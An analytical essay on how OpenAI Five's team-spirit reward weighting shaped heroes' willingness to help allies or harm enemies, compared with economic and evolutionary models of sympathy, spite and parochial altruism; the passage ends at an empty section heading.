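Suppose a hero can take one point from an enemy by giving up c points of its own. The enemy's loss adds 1/5 to the hero's final reward, and the hero's own loss takes away c·(1 − 4τ/5). The trade pays if

c < (1/5) / (1 − 4τ/5) = 1/(5 − 4τ).

Giving an ally one point adds τ/5 to a hero's reward, whereas taking one point from an enemy adds 1/5, so a hero would give up at most τ/(5 − 4τ) of its own points to give an ally one. To take one point from an enemy, a hero would let an ally lose at most (1/5)/(τ/5) = 1/τ points.

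| Team spirit (τ) | Own points it would pay to take 1 from an enemy | Own points it would pay to give 1 to an ally | Ally's points it would sacrifice to take 1 from an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising team spirit from 0.3 to 1 cut the weight on a hero's own points from 0.76 to 0.2, which made heroes more willing to give up those points for any purpose. The parameter was meant to make heroes share with their teammates. Because OpenAI never changed the weight on enemies, the increase also made heroes willing to give up nearly four times as many of their own points to do the same harm to an enemy.

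At τ = 1, each limit is also the right one for the team. The team's lead grows when a hero gives up less than one point to take a point from the enemy, and shrinks when the hero gives up more. At lower values of τ, a hero turns down some sacrifices that would widen the lead.

The last column shows that at τ = 0.3, a hero gains from a move that takes 1 point from an enemy and 3 from an ally. The hero's reward rises by 0.2 − 3 × 0.06 = 0.02, even though the move leaves its team 2 points worse off relative to the enemy.

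These rates apply only to Solo rewards. The time factor doesn't affect a trade whose gains and losses happen at the same time, since it shrinks both equally.

The rates matter even though one network controls all five heroes, because it learns to earn reward for whichever hero it is controlling. If training used the team's total reward for every action instead, all the limits would equal 1.

### The trades in play

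A hero competing for early creeps often has to choose between landing a last hit and attacking the enemy opposite. Suppose the attack would take the enemy from full health to half, which costs the enemy 0.56 points, and the last hit is worth 0.18. The hero should pay up to 0.56/(5 − 4τ) for the attack. That is 0.11 points at τ = 0, 0.15 at τ = 0.3 and 0.56 at τ = 1, so the hero should take the last hit early in training and attack later on, with the switch at a team spirit of about 0.47. (If the enemy then heals, it earns its 0.56 points back, so an attack with no follow-up gains much less than this.)

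Heroes face a similar choice when they can use a healing item on themselves or an ally. Suppose the item restores a quarter of a hero's maximum health. A hero at half health would gain 0.31 points by using it on itself, while an ally at a tenth of its health would gain 0.73, because the reward for regaining health is larger when health is low. The team gains more if the ally gets the item, but the hero's own reward is higher for giving it away only if team spirit is above about 0.79. In Rerun, where heroes could heal allies from the start, giving away such an item would have earned a hero more immediate reward than using it only after OpenAI raised team spirit to 0.8.

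Suppose a hero can either chase an enemy away from creeps worth 167 gold (1 point) or guard an ally while it collects 500 gold (3 points). At τ = 0.3, the hero earns 0.2 points for chasing the enemy and 0.18 for guarding the ally, so it chases the enemy. At τ = 1, chasing still earns 0.2 points but guarding earns 0.6, so the hero guards the ally.

Some sacrifices help an ally and hurt enemies together. Suppose a hero dies as bait while an ally kills two enemies. With the earlier round numbers, a kill gives the killer 2 points and costs the victim 1. The enemies' gains and losses cancel, because one of them gains 2 for killing the bait and two of them lose 1 each. That leaves the hero's own death and the ally's 4 points, for a total of

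−(1 − 4τ/5) + 4·τ/5 = 1.6τ − 1.

The hero loses 1 point at τ = 0 and 0.52 at τ = 0.3, but gains 0.28 at τ = 0.8 and 0.6 at τ = 1.

Team spirit can also make a hero more cautious. When a hero with low health attacks an enemy alone and one of the two will die, at τ = 0 the hero gains 2.2 if it gets the kill and loses 1.4 if it dies, so attacking raises its expected reward if the chance of a kill is above 39%. At τ = 1 the gain and the loss are both 0.6, so the chance must be above 50%. A selfish hero takes more risks here because it keeps most of the reward for the kill.

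Berner and colleagues report that human players are often cautious when their hero has low health, while OpenAI Five seemed to have a finely tuned sense of when attacking with a low-health hero was worth the risk. The final version had trained with team spirit at τ = 1, where a hero's reward gives it no more reason to protect itself than to protect an ally. This may partly explain the difference, though better timing could explain it just as well.

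### Over a whole game

Training maximizes the sum of all future rewards, so the exchange rates don't predict individual moves. For example, even a hero with no team spirit may have a good reason to save an ally.

After the subtraction, a win is worth 10 points more to a hero than a loss. With 20 minutes left, discounting at OpenAI Five's final horizon of 14 minutes reduces that difference to about 2.4 points. If saving an ally raises the team's chance of winning by ten percentage points, a selfish hero should give up to 0.24 points to do it. With a three-minute horizon, the same rescue would be worth about 0.001 points.

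Future rewards matter most when the immediate trade is close to even. A hero that leaves a 0.18-point creep for a stronger ally gives up a net 0.18·(1 − τ) points, which is 0.126 at τ = 0.3 and zero at τ = 1. At full team spirit, even a small benefit later in the game makes leaving the creep worthwhile.

### Sympathy and spite in economics

Economists have described concern for others with numbers like these since the nineteenth century. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth considered two people making a contract, X with utility P and Y with utility Π. If X has some sympathy for Y, Edgeworth suggested, X aims to maximize

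P + λΠ,

where λ is a coefficient of effective sympathy. An egoist has λ = 0, and a pure utilitarian, who counts another person's pleasure equally with their own, has λ = 1. Edgeworth thought there could be any number of positions in between, where the happiness of others "counts for a fraction".

A hero's reward takes the same form after division by the weight on its own points:

ρ_i + λ·(sum of allies' raw rewards) − α·(sum of enemies' raw rewards),

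with λ = τ/(5 − 4τ) and α = 1/(5 − 4τ). The exchange rates are therefore coefficients of sympathy and of its opposite. They also show that the team spirit scale is misleading in the middle. A team spirit of 0.5 sounds like a hero that cares half as much about each ally as about itself, but its coefficient of sympathy is only 0.17.

Edgeworth used the coefficient to work out what bargains people would settle on. Two people with no sympathy for each other have a range of agreements from which neither can gain unless the other loses. As their sympathy becomes complete, that range shrinks to the agreement with the greatest total utility. Two heroes dividing the creeps in a lane are in a similar position. With low team spirit they disagree about who should get the gold, but at τ = 1 they both want whatever division earns the team most.

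Auction theorists have studied the negative coefficient. Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, assume that a losing bidder suffers a loss of α times the winner's surplus, which is the object's value to the winner minus the price.

Spite changes behaviour most clearly in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who cares only about their own gain should bid what the object is worth to them. A spiteful bidder should usually bid more, because a losing bid can still raise the price for the winner. But they risk winning and paying more than the object is worth to them.

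Morgan and colleagues work through a case with two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the rival bids truthfully and α = 1, a bidder with value v should bid (v + 1)/2. Someone who values the object at 0.5 therefore bids 0.75. The same calculation for any α gives a bid of

(v + α)/(1 + α).

A hero's coefficient is 0.2 at τ = 0, which would give a bid of 0.58, and 1 at τ = 1, which would give a bid of 0.75. The bid depends only on the bidder's weight on the rival relative to its own surplus, so it would rise if the bidder's own surplus counted for less, even if its dislike of the rival stayed the same. Team spirit affects how a hero treats its enemies in this way, by making the hero's own reward count for less.

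*Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, by Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, gives a bidder's own profit and its competitors' losses weights that add up to 1. The scale runs from pure self-interest to complete malice, where a bidder cares only about competitors' losses. On this scale, a hero facing a single enemy would put 0.17 of the weight on the enemy's loss at τ = 0 and 0.5 at τ = 1. OpenAI's formula never goes above 0.5, so a hero never gives up more than one point of its own to take one point from the enemy.

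Some evidence suggests that people have preferences like this. Bidders in laboratory auctions often bid more than self-interest would justify. Risk aversion can explain this in ordinary sealed-bid auctions, where winners pay their own bid. But Morgan and colleagues point out that it can't explain overbidding in second-price auctions, where bidding one's value is best whatever one's attitude to risk. *Spite vs. risk*, a later experiment using an auction in which losers also pay, found spite a more convincing explanation than risk aversion.

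Bidders may also respond to spite in others. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* models bidders who know what the object is worth to their rivals. Bidders with lower values overbid, and bidders with higher values respond by bidding less than their own value, which lowers the price the rival would pay. The experimental results broadly fit the model. OpenAI's formula doesn't include reciprocity, since the weight on an enemy is −1/5 regardless of how that enemy has behaved.

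### Is it spite?

Spite here means accepting a loss in order to lower another's payoff. Whether a hero acts spitefully depends on whether we measure the loss in raw or final reward. At τ = 1, a hero that gives up 0.9 points of raw reward to take 1 from an enemy is clearly spiteful by the raw measure, but not by the final one, because its final reward rises by 0.02.

We also wouldn't normally call it spite when a chess player gives up a pawn to capture a rook, because the player is weakening the opponent in order to win. Most harm in Dota 2 has the same purpose. An enemy with less gold has worse items and is easier to beat.

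Auction theorists use "spite" both for wanting a rival to lose and for expecting to gain from the rival's loss. Brandt and colleagues allow that bidders may be inherently spiteful, but also that in a closed market, a competitor's loss is likely to benefit a bidder later. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* also distinguishes psychological effects from the long-term benefits of making competitors worse off. Morgan and colleagues' results hold whether the motive is envy or "a shrewd calculation".

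OpenAI's reward combines the two. The designers had a practical reason for subtracting the enemy's reward, but doing so rewards heroes for an enemy's loss even when it doesn't affect who wins. In the last seconds of a game that is already decided, stopping an enemy from collecting 167 gold can't change the result, but at τ = 1 a hero would still give up as much as 166 gold to do it. "Spite" is a fair description of that trade. The word wouldn't fit the agent that Berner and colleagues trained only on wins and losses, which had nothing to gain from hurting an enemy unless doing so helped it win.

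(Biologists define costs and benefits by their effect on reproduction, so spite in evolution is a different matter.)

### What kind of game is it?

Team spirit also affects which game-theoretic guarantees apply to the result. In a finite two-player zero-sum game where players may randomize, there is a fixed value that one player can guarantee itself and the other can prevent it from exceeding, no matter who commits to a strategy first. This is the minimax theorem, and it is why an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent in such a game.

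Below τ = 1, Dota 2 with OpenAI's reward is a ten-player zero-sum game, and the theorem doesn't apply. Being zero-sum means little with more than two players, because any game becomes zero-sum if we add a player who does nothing and receives the negative of everyone else's total.

Teammates can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each acts to raise its own reward and both end up worse off. Suppose two allies can each make the move described earlier, which takes 1 point from an enemy and 3 from the other ally. At τ = 0.3, each gains 0.02 by making the move, whatever the other does. If both make it, each loses 3 × 0.76 for its own lost points and 3 × 0.06 for its ally's, and gains 2 × 0.2 for the enemies', so each ends up 2.06 points worse off than if neither had made it. At τ = 1, the move lowers a hero's reward by 0.4, so neither makes it.

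At τ = 1, teammates' rewards no longer conflict, and the game is zero-sum between the two teams. If each team had a single controller, it would be a two-player game and the minimax theorem would apply. But five heroes that choose their moves separately can't always do what a single controller could.

Suppose two heroes want to attack one of two towers, and a single defender has to guess which. The attack succeeds only if both heroes go to the same tower and the defender goes to the other. If the heroes choose independently, they can guarantee success at most a quarter of the time, by each picking a tower at random. If they share a coin toss that the defender can't see, they can always go to the same tower and succeed half the time.

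If the defender instead has to announce its odds first, the heroes can both go to the tower it is less likely to defend. Whatever odds it chooses, they succeed at least half the time without any coin. So when heroes choose independently, the result depends on who commits first, which the minimax theorem rules out for two players. The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) describe this as a major shortcoming of the standard solution for teams that can't communicate. The theorem holds again if teammates can agree on a plan before play, even if they can't communicate during it.

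That standard solution comes from *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997), which covers games where a team with a common payoff faces a single adversary and teammates randomize separately. The team chooses the strategies with the best worst-case result, which is one in four in the example, and von Stengel and Koller showed that these strategies are part of an equilibrium. According to *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016), such an equilibrium always exists and is unique except in degenerate cases. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the existence proof to some games with infinitely many strategies.

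The equilibrium exists, but it can be hard to find. According to the 2021 lecture notes, finding it is very hard when teammates can never communicate, sometimes hard when they can plan beforehand, and possible in polynomial time (reasonably fast) when they can talk privately during play.

OpenAI Five probably had a good substitute for a secret coin. Each hero chose its actions partly at random, and its teammates saw almost everything it saw, while much of the map was hidden from the enemy. If one hero happened to set off towards a tower unseen by the enemy, the other four could follow. As long as they had a few seconds to react, the heroes would agree on a random choice that the enemy didn't know about.

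### Can self-play find the equilibrium?

Berner and colleagues hypothesize that their methods can solve any continuous two-team zero-sum environment that can be run in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. OpenAI Five supports this for one game if "solve" means reaching a very high standard of play, but there are theoretical reasons to doubt the hypothesis if it means finding an equilibrium.

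*Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2021) constructs a simple family of these games in which four common learning methods fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even when they start close to it. The most basic of the four is gradient descent-ascent, in which each side keeps making small changes that improve its result against the other side's current strategy. The paper also proposes a method based on control theory that, under some conditions, converges from starting points close to the equilibrium.

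Their result means that making the game zero-sum between two teams doesn't guarantee that self-play will settle on an equilibrium. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's training must fail, because PPO with a pool of older opponents is not one of the four methods, and a failure in specially constructed games may not carry over to Dota 2.

Rerun gives more direct evidence that OpenAI Five had not found a strategy that was safe against any opponent. OpenAI Five won less than 2% of its games against Rerun, whereas such a strategy should have won close to half, allowing for sides and hero choices. The two sides in Dota 2 are nearly equal, and OpenAI Five itself estimated the favoured side's chance of winning at 53 or 54% before anyone had picked a hero.

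This may be partly because OpenAI Five trained to maximize its lead in points, and an equilibrium in points needn't be safe in terms of wins. Still, such a lopsided result suggests that OpenAI Five was far from any equilibrium, even after training at τ = 1 in a two-team zero-sum game, the kind with the strongest theoretical guarantees.

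## When does evolution favour helping insiders and harming outsiders?

OpenAI set how much each hero's reward depended on its allies and enemies. Training changed the policy to earn more of that reward, but nothing a hero did could change how the reward was weighted. Evolution, however, can change how much animals care about others. If animals that care about their group leave more offspring than animals that don't, and the offspring inherit that concern, it becomes more common.

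Saying that training "selects for" hostility means that hostile actions earn more of a reward that someone has already fixed. In evolution, the phrase can also mean that a taste for hostility spreads because those who have it do better. Economists study the spread of such tastes with the "indirect approach", in which individuals act on inherited preferences but selection depends only on their material payoffs. A taste for revenge, for example, spreads only if avengers end up materially better off than everyone else, however much they enjoy it.

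### Hamilton's rule

Costly help is hard to explain because it lowers the helper's own number of offspring. The biologist Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, pointed out that a gene can also spread through the helper's relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it. Biologists summarize his result as Hamilton's rule. Selection favours an act if

RB > C,

where C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient and R is how closely the two are related. Both C and B measure reproduction. Full siblings have R = 1/2, so giving up one offspring pays if it lets a sibling raise more than two extra.

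Like Edgeworth's coefficient of sympathy, the r in Hamilton's rule is a weight on another's gains relative to one's own. Under OpenAI's formula, when team spirit is about 0.83, a hero values an ally's points at half its own, the same weight Hamilton's rule gives a sibling's offspring. But the heroes' loyalties had nothing to do with similarity. In four games out of five, the same network controlled all ten heroes. If the heroes in those games had been organisms, they would all have been clones, and relatedness would have given them no reason to favour allies over enemies.

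### Spite and negative relatedness

Biologists call an act spiteful if it reduces the reproduction of both the actor and the recipient. In Hamilton's rule, the cost to the actor (C) is then positive and the benefit to the recipient (B) is negative, so RB can exceed C only if relatedness (R) is negative too. Hamilton worked out this case in 1970. According to *Developments in the theory of social evolution* (Gardner, 2004), biologists neglected it partly because many of them thought of relatedness as a probability, which can't be negative.

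Relatedness (R) can be negative if it measures genetic similarity compared with the population average. A randomly chosen individual then has R = 0, and anyone less similar to the actor than average has R below 0. Harming such an individual makes room for others who are more likely to carry the actor's genes.

In a small population, everyone else is slightly less similar to the actor than average, because the average includes the actor. Suppose there are N individuals whose relatedness to the actor averages zero. The actor's relatedness to itself is 1, so that of the other N − 1 must add up to −1, which gives each of them an average of

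R = −1/(N − 1).

With ten individuals, relatedness is about −0.11. Evolution could then favour an act that deprived a rival of two offspring, even if the actor lost up to 0.22 offspring of its own. With 1,000 individuals, that limit falls to 0.002. Gardner notes that Hamilton thought strongly negative relatedness biologically implausible.

Some individuals in a population differ from the actor by more than this average, and an actor that can recognize them can harm them selectively. In fire ants, for example, workers that carry a particular gene kill queens that lack it. Biologists call this a greenbeard effect, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them treat others with green beards well.

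### Doing better than the others

The economist Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, reached the same number without mentioning relatives. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a rare mutant can't displace once everyone else uses it. The original definition assumed an infinite population, and Schaffer extended it to finite ones.

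Suppose one mutant, i, appears in a population of N. Its strategy spreads if it earns more than the others do on average, so it matters whether

π_i − (1/(N − 1))·(sum of the others' payoffs)

is positive, where π_i is the mutant's own payoff. The mutant can raise this difference by earning more or by making the others earn less. Selection therefore acts as if each individual put a weight of 1 on its own payoff and −1/(N − 1) on everyone else's. In an infinite population, one mutant can't noticeably lower the others' average, so only its own payoff counts.

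In one example, two individuals compete for a prize of 100, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their total effort. If both care only about their own payoff, each spends 25 and earns 25 on average. In a population of just these two, the evolutionarily stable effort is 50. Both then earn nothing on average, but a mutant that spent less would earn less than its rival.

These weights add up to zero, as OpenAI's do. The table compares the two sets for ten individuals, with OpenAI's weights divided by the weight on the hero's own points.

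| | Own payoff | Each teammate's | Each opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaffer's result, N = 10 | 1 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| OpenAI Five, τ = 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.20 |
| OpenAI Five, τ = 0.3 | 1 | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| OpenAI Five, τ = 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In Schaffer's result, teammates are rivals just as much as opponents are. OpenAI's formula would reproduce his weights exactly if team spirit were −1, which would reward heroes for their teammates' losses, but OpenAI never set it below zero. Competition within a small population can therefore explain why evolution favours harming others, but not, by itself, why anyone would spare their own group.

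### Who competes with whom

Evolution can still favour spite in a large population if individuals compete mainly with their neighbours. In *Spite and the scale of competition*, Gardner and West (2004) show that local competition makes the conditions for spite less restrictive than biologists had assumed, and that earlier models in which spite evolved had often implicitly included it.

A simple model shows how this works. An individual lives in a group of N that are no more related to it than average, in a very large population. It gives up c offspring to cost one neighbour one offspring, which leaves room for c + 1 more. Suppose the group fills a fraction k of that room, shared equally, and outsiders fill the rest. The actor gets back k(c + 1)/N, so the act pays if

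c < k/(N − k).

In a group of ten, the limit is about 0.11 when all competition is local (k = 1), 0.05 when half is local, and zero when none is. Fully local competition therefore gives the same result as a total population of ten.

Local competition also works against altruism. When animals stay near where they were born, their neighbours tend to be relatives, which should favour helping. But a helped relative then competes with the helper's other relatives for the same space. Gardner describes models from 1992 in which the two effects cancel exactly, however far the animals disperse.

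Bacteria provide some of the evidence for this theory. Many strains release toxins that kill competitors but not close relatives. In laboratory experiments with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, spiteful strains did better when competition was local than when it was global. They also did better when relatedness among neighbours was intermediate rather than high, which makes sense because a bacterium surrounded by relatives has few competitors to kill.

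OpenAI Five's training made competition entirely local by subtracting the average reward of the five enemies in the same game from each hero's reward. If OpenAI had instead subtracted the average reward of all heroes in a thousand separate games, the weight on each enemy's reward would have been about −0.0001. Two opposing teams would then again have had a reason to farm instead of fighting each other.

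Whether harm under local competition counts as spite depends on when we measure the cost. In the simple model, the actor first gives up c offspring but later gets back more than c, so over its lifetime the act looks selfish. Patel and colleagues (2020) describe the argument that true spite requires kin discrimination, where the actor directs harm at individuals who are genetically less similar to it. The model's actor doesn't do this. OpenAI's heroes raised the same difficulty about measuring cost, because a sacrifice in raw reward could be a gain in final reward.

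Altruism and spite are also hard to tell apart when the total number of offspring is fixed, because helping one individual then means harming others. *How to distinguish altruism from spite* (2013) treats this as the hardest case for its argument that the two are distinct. The paper adds up an act's lifetime effects on every member of the population, including those the actor never meets.

### A contest between two groups

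*Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict* (Konrad and Morath, 2011) applies Schaffer's criterion to a population split into two groups. Its model resembles the situation of OpenAI's heroes because individuals can weight their own group and the other group differently.

Each group has n members, and each member i chooses an effort x_i, which costs it x_i. If the groups' total efforts are X_A and X_B, group A wins with probability

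p_A = X_A / (X_A + X_B).

Every member of the winning group gets a prize Q, so the payoff of a member of group A is p_A·Q − x_i. Members are tempted to free-ride, because they get the prize whether or not they contributed.

Suppose first that everyone cares only about their own payoff and chooses the same effort x. A little more effort by one member raises its group's chance of winning by 1/(4nx) per unit spent, which is worth Q/(4nx) to that member. In equilibrium this equals the cost of 1, so

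x = Q/(4n).

Now apply Schaffer's criterion. When one member's extra effort raises its group's chance of winning, its n − 1 allies gain as much as it does, without paying for it. That lowers its standing relative to them. But each of the n opponents loses the same amount. There is one more opponent than there are allies, so the other 2n − 1 individuals lose one share in total, and their average falls by 1/(2n − 1) of a share. This makes effort more valuable by a factor of 1 + 1/(2n − 1), or 2n/(2n − 1), and the stable effort is

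x = Q / (2(2n − 1)).

With five on each side and a prize of 100, self-interested members spend 5 each and the stable effort is about 5.6.

Konrad and Morath then ask which preferences would lead individuals to choose this effort. Each member now maximizes

its own payoff + a·(sum of allies' payoffs) − s·(sum of opponents' payoffs),

where a measures altruism towards the group and s measures spite towards the other one. This has the same form as a hero's reward after division by its own weight. If everyone has the same a and s, each chooses an effort of

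(Q/(4n))·(1 + a(n − 1) + sn).

Setting this equal to the stable effort gives

a(n − 1) + sn = 1/(2n − 1).

Every non-negative pair of a and s that satisfies this equation is evolutionarily stable. The table gives the two ends of the range for three group sizes.

| Members per group | Altruism if there is no spite | Spite if there is no altruism |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
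| 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Mixtures lie in between. With five members, for instance, an altruism of about 0.014 combined with a spite of 0.011 is also stable.

Altruism and spite can replace each other in this contest because an individual chooses only how much effort to make. More effort both helps allies and hurts opponents, so either motive can make an individual work harder. If a mutation made an individual more altruistic, it would make too much effort, and a matching fall in spite would bring its effort back to the stable level.

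The model's main weakness as an explanation of group loyalty is that selection determines how hard individuals fight, but many motives would produce the same effort. Schaffer's weights for ten individuals, a = −1/9 and s = 1/9, also satisfy the equation. Konrad and Morath's set excludes them only because the model rules out ill will towards allies. So the model shows that altruism towards one's group is compatible with selection, but not that selection favours it over a dislike of everyone.

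Konrad and Morath assume that nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, and that each individual believes all the others share its own. A mutant's belief is then wrong, but they show that the result still holds if the mutant knows the others' preferences. Because preferences are hidden, the result cannot rely on a common explanation of altruism, that others recognise altruists and treat them better. The result also does not depend on kinship or on groups staying together, since it would be the same if members were reshuffled into new groups every generation.

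They contrast their model with one by Eaton and colleagues, in which individuals choose separately how much to produce and how much to seize. Altruism can develop through one activity and spite through the other, but only if preferences are visible. Cheikbossian (2021), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group altruism in intergroup conflict over (local) public goods*, finds that altruism towards the group is more likely to be stable when there are more rival groups, or when members' efforts complement each other.

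OpenAI's weights are far stronger than any that would be stable in Konrad and Morath's contest. With five on each side and a prize of 100, heroes with those weights would each spend 10 at τ = 0 and 50 at τ = 1, while the stable amount is 5.6. At τ = 1 they would spend as much as they won on average. In the contest, a mutant that fought less hard would do better and spread, but OpenAI's training could not replace the weights.

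Schaffer's criterion can also make peace harder to reach. In *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2013), Konrad and Morath find that evolutionarily stable preferences lead players to fight over a resource when players who care only about their own payoff would agree to divide it. Suppose two equally strong players can split 100 or fight the contest described earlier, in which players who care only about their own payoff earn 25 each. Those players would accept any share above 25. A player who cares about the difference between their payoffs would refuse 40, because the other player would get 60, while a fight would leave them equal on average.

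### War and altruism together

In Konrad and Morath's model, altruism and hostility are substitutes. But *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) presents a simulation in which neither can spread without the other. Choi and Bowles call people "parochial" if they are hostile to outsiders, and use "parochial altruism" for hostility that also benefits one's own group at a personal cost.

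Each simulated person is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant. This gives four types:

| | Parochial | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Contributes to the group and fights for it | Contributes and trades with peaceful outsiders |
| Not altruistic | Shuns outsiders but won't fight | Contributes nothing and trades with peaceful outsiders |

An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which its group of 26 shares equally. It gets back less than 0.001 from its own contribution, so it loses about 0.009 each generation. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant person in the other group, or 0.026 if all of them are tolerant. A parochial person misses out on that 0.026, which is nearly three times what an altruist loses.

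Every generation, each of the 20 groups meets another. The meeting is hostile with probability 1 minus the product of the two groups' tolerant fractions. A hostile meeting turns into war with probability equal to the difference between the groups' fractions of parochial altruists, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger side wins, it also kills a share of the losers equal to 2.5 times the difference in parochial altruist fractions, and the winners' offspring take the empty places. Otherwise the war ends in a draw.

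Suppose parochial altruists make up 80% of one group and 50% of another, and everyone else is tolerant. A meeting between them is hostile with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and a hostile meeting leads to war 30% of the time, so the overall chance of war is 27%. If the stronger group wins, it kills 75% of the losers who survived the fighting, so a group with even a moderate advantage in fighters can nearly wipe out its rival.

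The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people were altruists, 15% were parochial, and 4% were both. In the warlike state, about 85% of people had each trait, two-thirds were parochial altruists, and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. Populations stayed in one state for long periods, but a run of chance events could move them to the other in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

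Neither altruism nor parochialism spreads alone. Tolerant altruists make sacrifices to help their group but don't fight, so their altruism doesn't help the group win wars, and it puts them at a disadvantage within the group. Parochial people who aren't altruistic give up trade with outsiders but won't risk death in battle. Only people with both traits fight, and only groups with many fighters expand.

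Being a fighter still leaves the individual worse off. Choi and Bowles calculate that in most states of the population, a person would lose more offspring by becoming a parochial altruist than by contributing to the group's shared benefit. The trait survives because wars tend to break out between unequal groups. Most fighters belong to the stronger side, so the gains from victory go mainly to other parochial altruists.

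Larger groups and more migration make groups more alike, which reduces both war and the share of fighters. Killing more of the losers has the opposite effect. Wars are most frequent when between 40% and 70% of the population are parochial altruists, because groups then differ most. When almost everyone is a fighter, groups are too evenly matched to fight often.

### Objections to the simulation

An obvious concern is how much war the simulation needs, since most people in a peaceful society would gain nothing by being ready to fight. In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. Choi and Bowles reply that archaeological and ethnographic evidence suggests more than three times that rate among early human groups. If that estimate is right, the simulation's death rate isn't too high, but the real deaths may not have come from the kind of war it models, in which victors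 kill much of a rival group and take its land.

The simulation also assumes that only people hostile to outsiders fight. A tolerant altruist never does, even if outsiders attack its group. Real people who would happily trade with their neighbours may still defend their families. If the simulation included such people, altruism might spread through defence alone, without hostility to outsiders. Choi and Bowles can't rule this out with only four types, so their result that altruism needs parochialism holds only if peaceful people contribute nothing to defence.

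Biologists also disagree about whether group conflict is a separate cause of altruism. Choi and Bowles say that preference for close kin plays no part in their result, because the groups are large and people migrate and mate at random. But Gardner treats selection between groups as mathematically equivalent to kin selection, and defines relatedness to include any statistical association between those who help and those who benefit. The simulation has such an association, since fighters mostly share their victories with other fighters. So both descriptions can be right about the same events, and the disagreement doesn't affect which traits spread.

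Choi and Bowles argue that genes for parochial altruism could have spread if they existed, but they don't claim that people carry such genes. They add that teaching and experience can readily redirect or override human hostility to outsiders, and that a model of present-day behaviour would have to include cultural learning.

An experiment in Papua New Guinea has been cited as evidence of parochial altruism in living people. Participants could pay to punish someone who had treated another person ungenerously. They gave more to members of their own language group, and they punished outsiders more severely than insiders for being ungenerous to a member of that group. Each unit spent on punishment took three from the target. A hero would give up one unit of reward to take three from an opponent only if its team spirit were above 0.5. But the punishers were responding to an offence against a member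 of their own group, so the experiment doesn't show that they wanted to harm outsiders who had done nothing wrong.

### Do people want to help their group or harm the other?

*Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016), a collection of papers on the hypothesis, splits it into "in-group love" and "out-group hate". A soldier's sacrifice could come from either, because it helps one side by hurting the other. *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) introduces a game that separates the two motives.

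Players belong to one of two groups, and each receives some money, which they can keep or contribute to either of two pools. The first pool benefits the player's own group. The second provides the same benefit but also takes money from the other group. Contributing costs the same in both cases, so anyone with even a slight wish to hurt the other group should choose the second pool.

Players' contributions went almost entirely to the harmless pool. When group members could talk before playing, they contributed more to that pool, but not to the harmful one. In an older version of the game, players could help their group only by contributing to the harmful pool, so their contributions looked like aggression. Once players had a harmless alternative, it became clear that most contributors had wanted to help their group.

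Agents with OpenAI's reward would play very differently. Suppose each group has three members and a unit of money is worth 2 to a player who keeps it. Contributing it gives 1 to each member of the player's group, including the player, and the harmful pool also takes 1 from each opponent. With OpenAI's formula adapted to teams of three, the options are worth:

| | τ = 0 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
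| Keep it | 2 | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| Help own group | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Help own group and harm the other | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When team spirit (τ) is 0, keeping the money and using the harmful pool are equally good. At any higher value, the harmful pool is better. More sharing within the team makes an agent more willing to contribute, but the harmless pool is never the best choice because the weight on opponents stays negative.

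Konrad and Morath's stable preferences don't fit the players' choices either. In groups of three, their most altruistic stable individual puts a weight of 0.1 on each ally. That individual would contribute nothing, because contributing to the harmless pool is worth 1.2 to it and keeping the money is worth 2. Any spite would make the harmful pool better than the harmless one. The players' generosity must have come from something outside the model, such as a norm of doing one's share.

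Players who chose the harmless pool acted like tolerant altruists, the type that contributes but doesn't fight. That type was uncommon in both states where Choi and Bowles's simulated populations spent most of their time. The players' choice counts against the idea that people help their group only as part of a general hostility to outsiders. It doesn't rule out hostility that appears only under threat, since the players in a laboratory game risked some money and had no history with the other group.

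Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, tested groups with a history, namely football fans and supporters of political parties. Even these participants were generally reluctant to harm the other group, except when the groups were divided over moral questions.

Weisel and Böhm also created a version in which players could help their own group alone, or help both groups at no extra cost to themselves. In this version, greater enmity between the groups did make players less willing to help the other side. People may refuse to give money to a rival group even if they wouldn't take money from it. A weight of zero on outsiders would not explain this pattern, because a player who didn't care about them would have no reason to prefer either option.

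### Few separate choices in Dota 2

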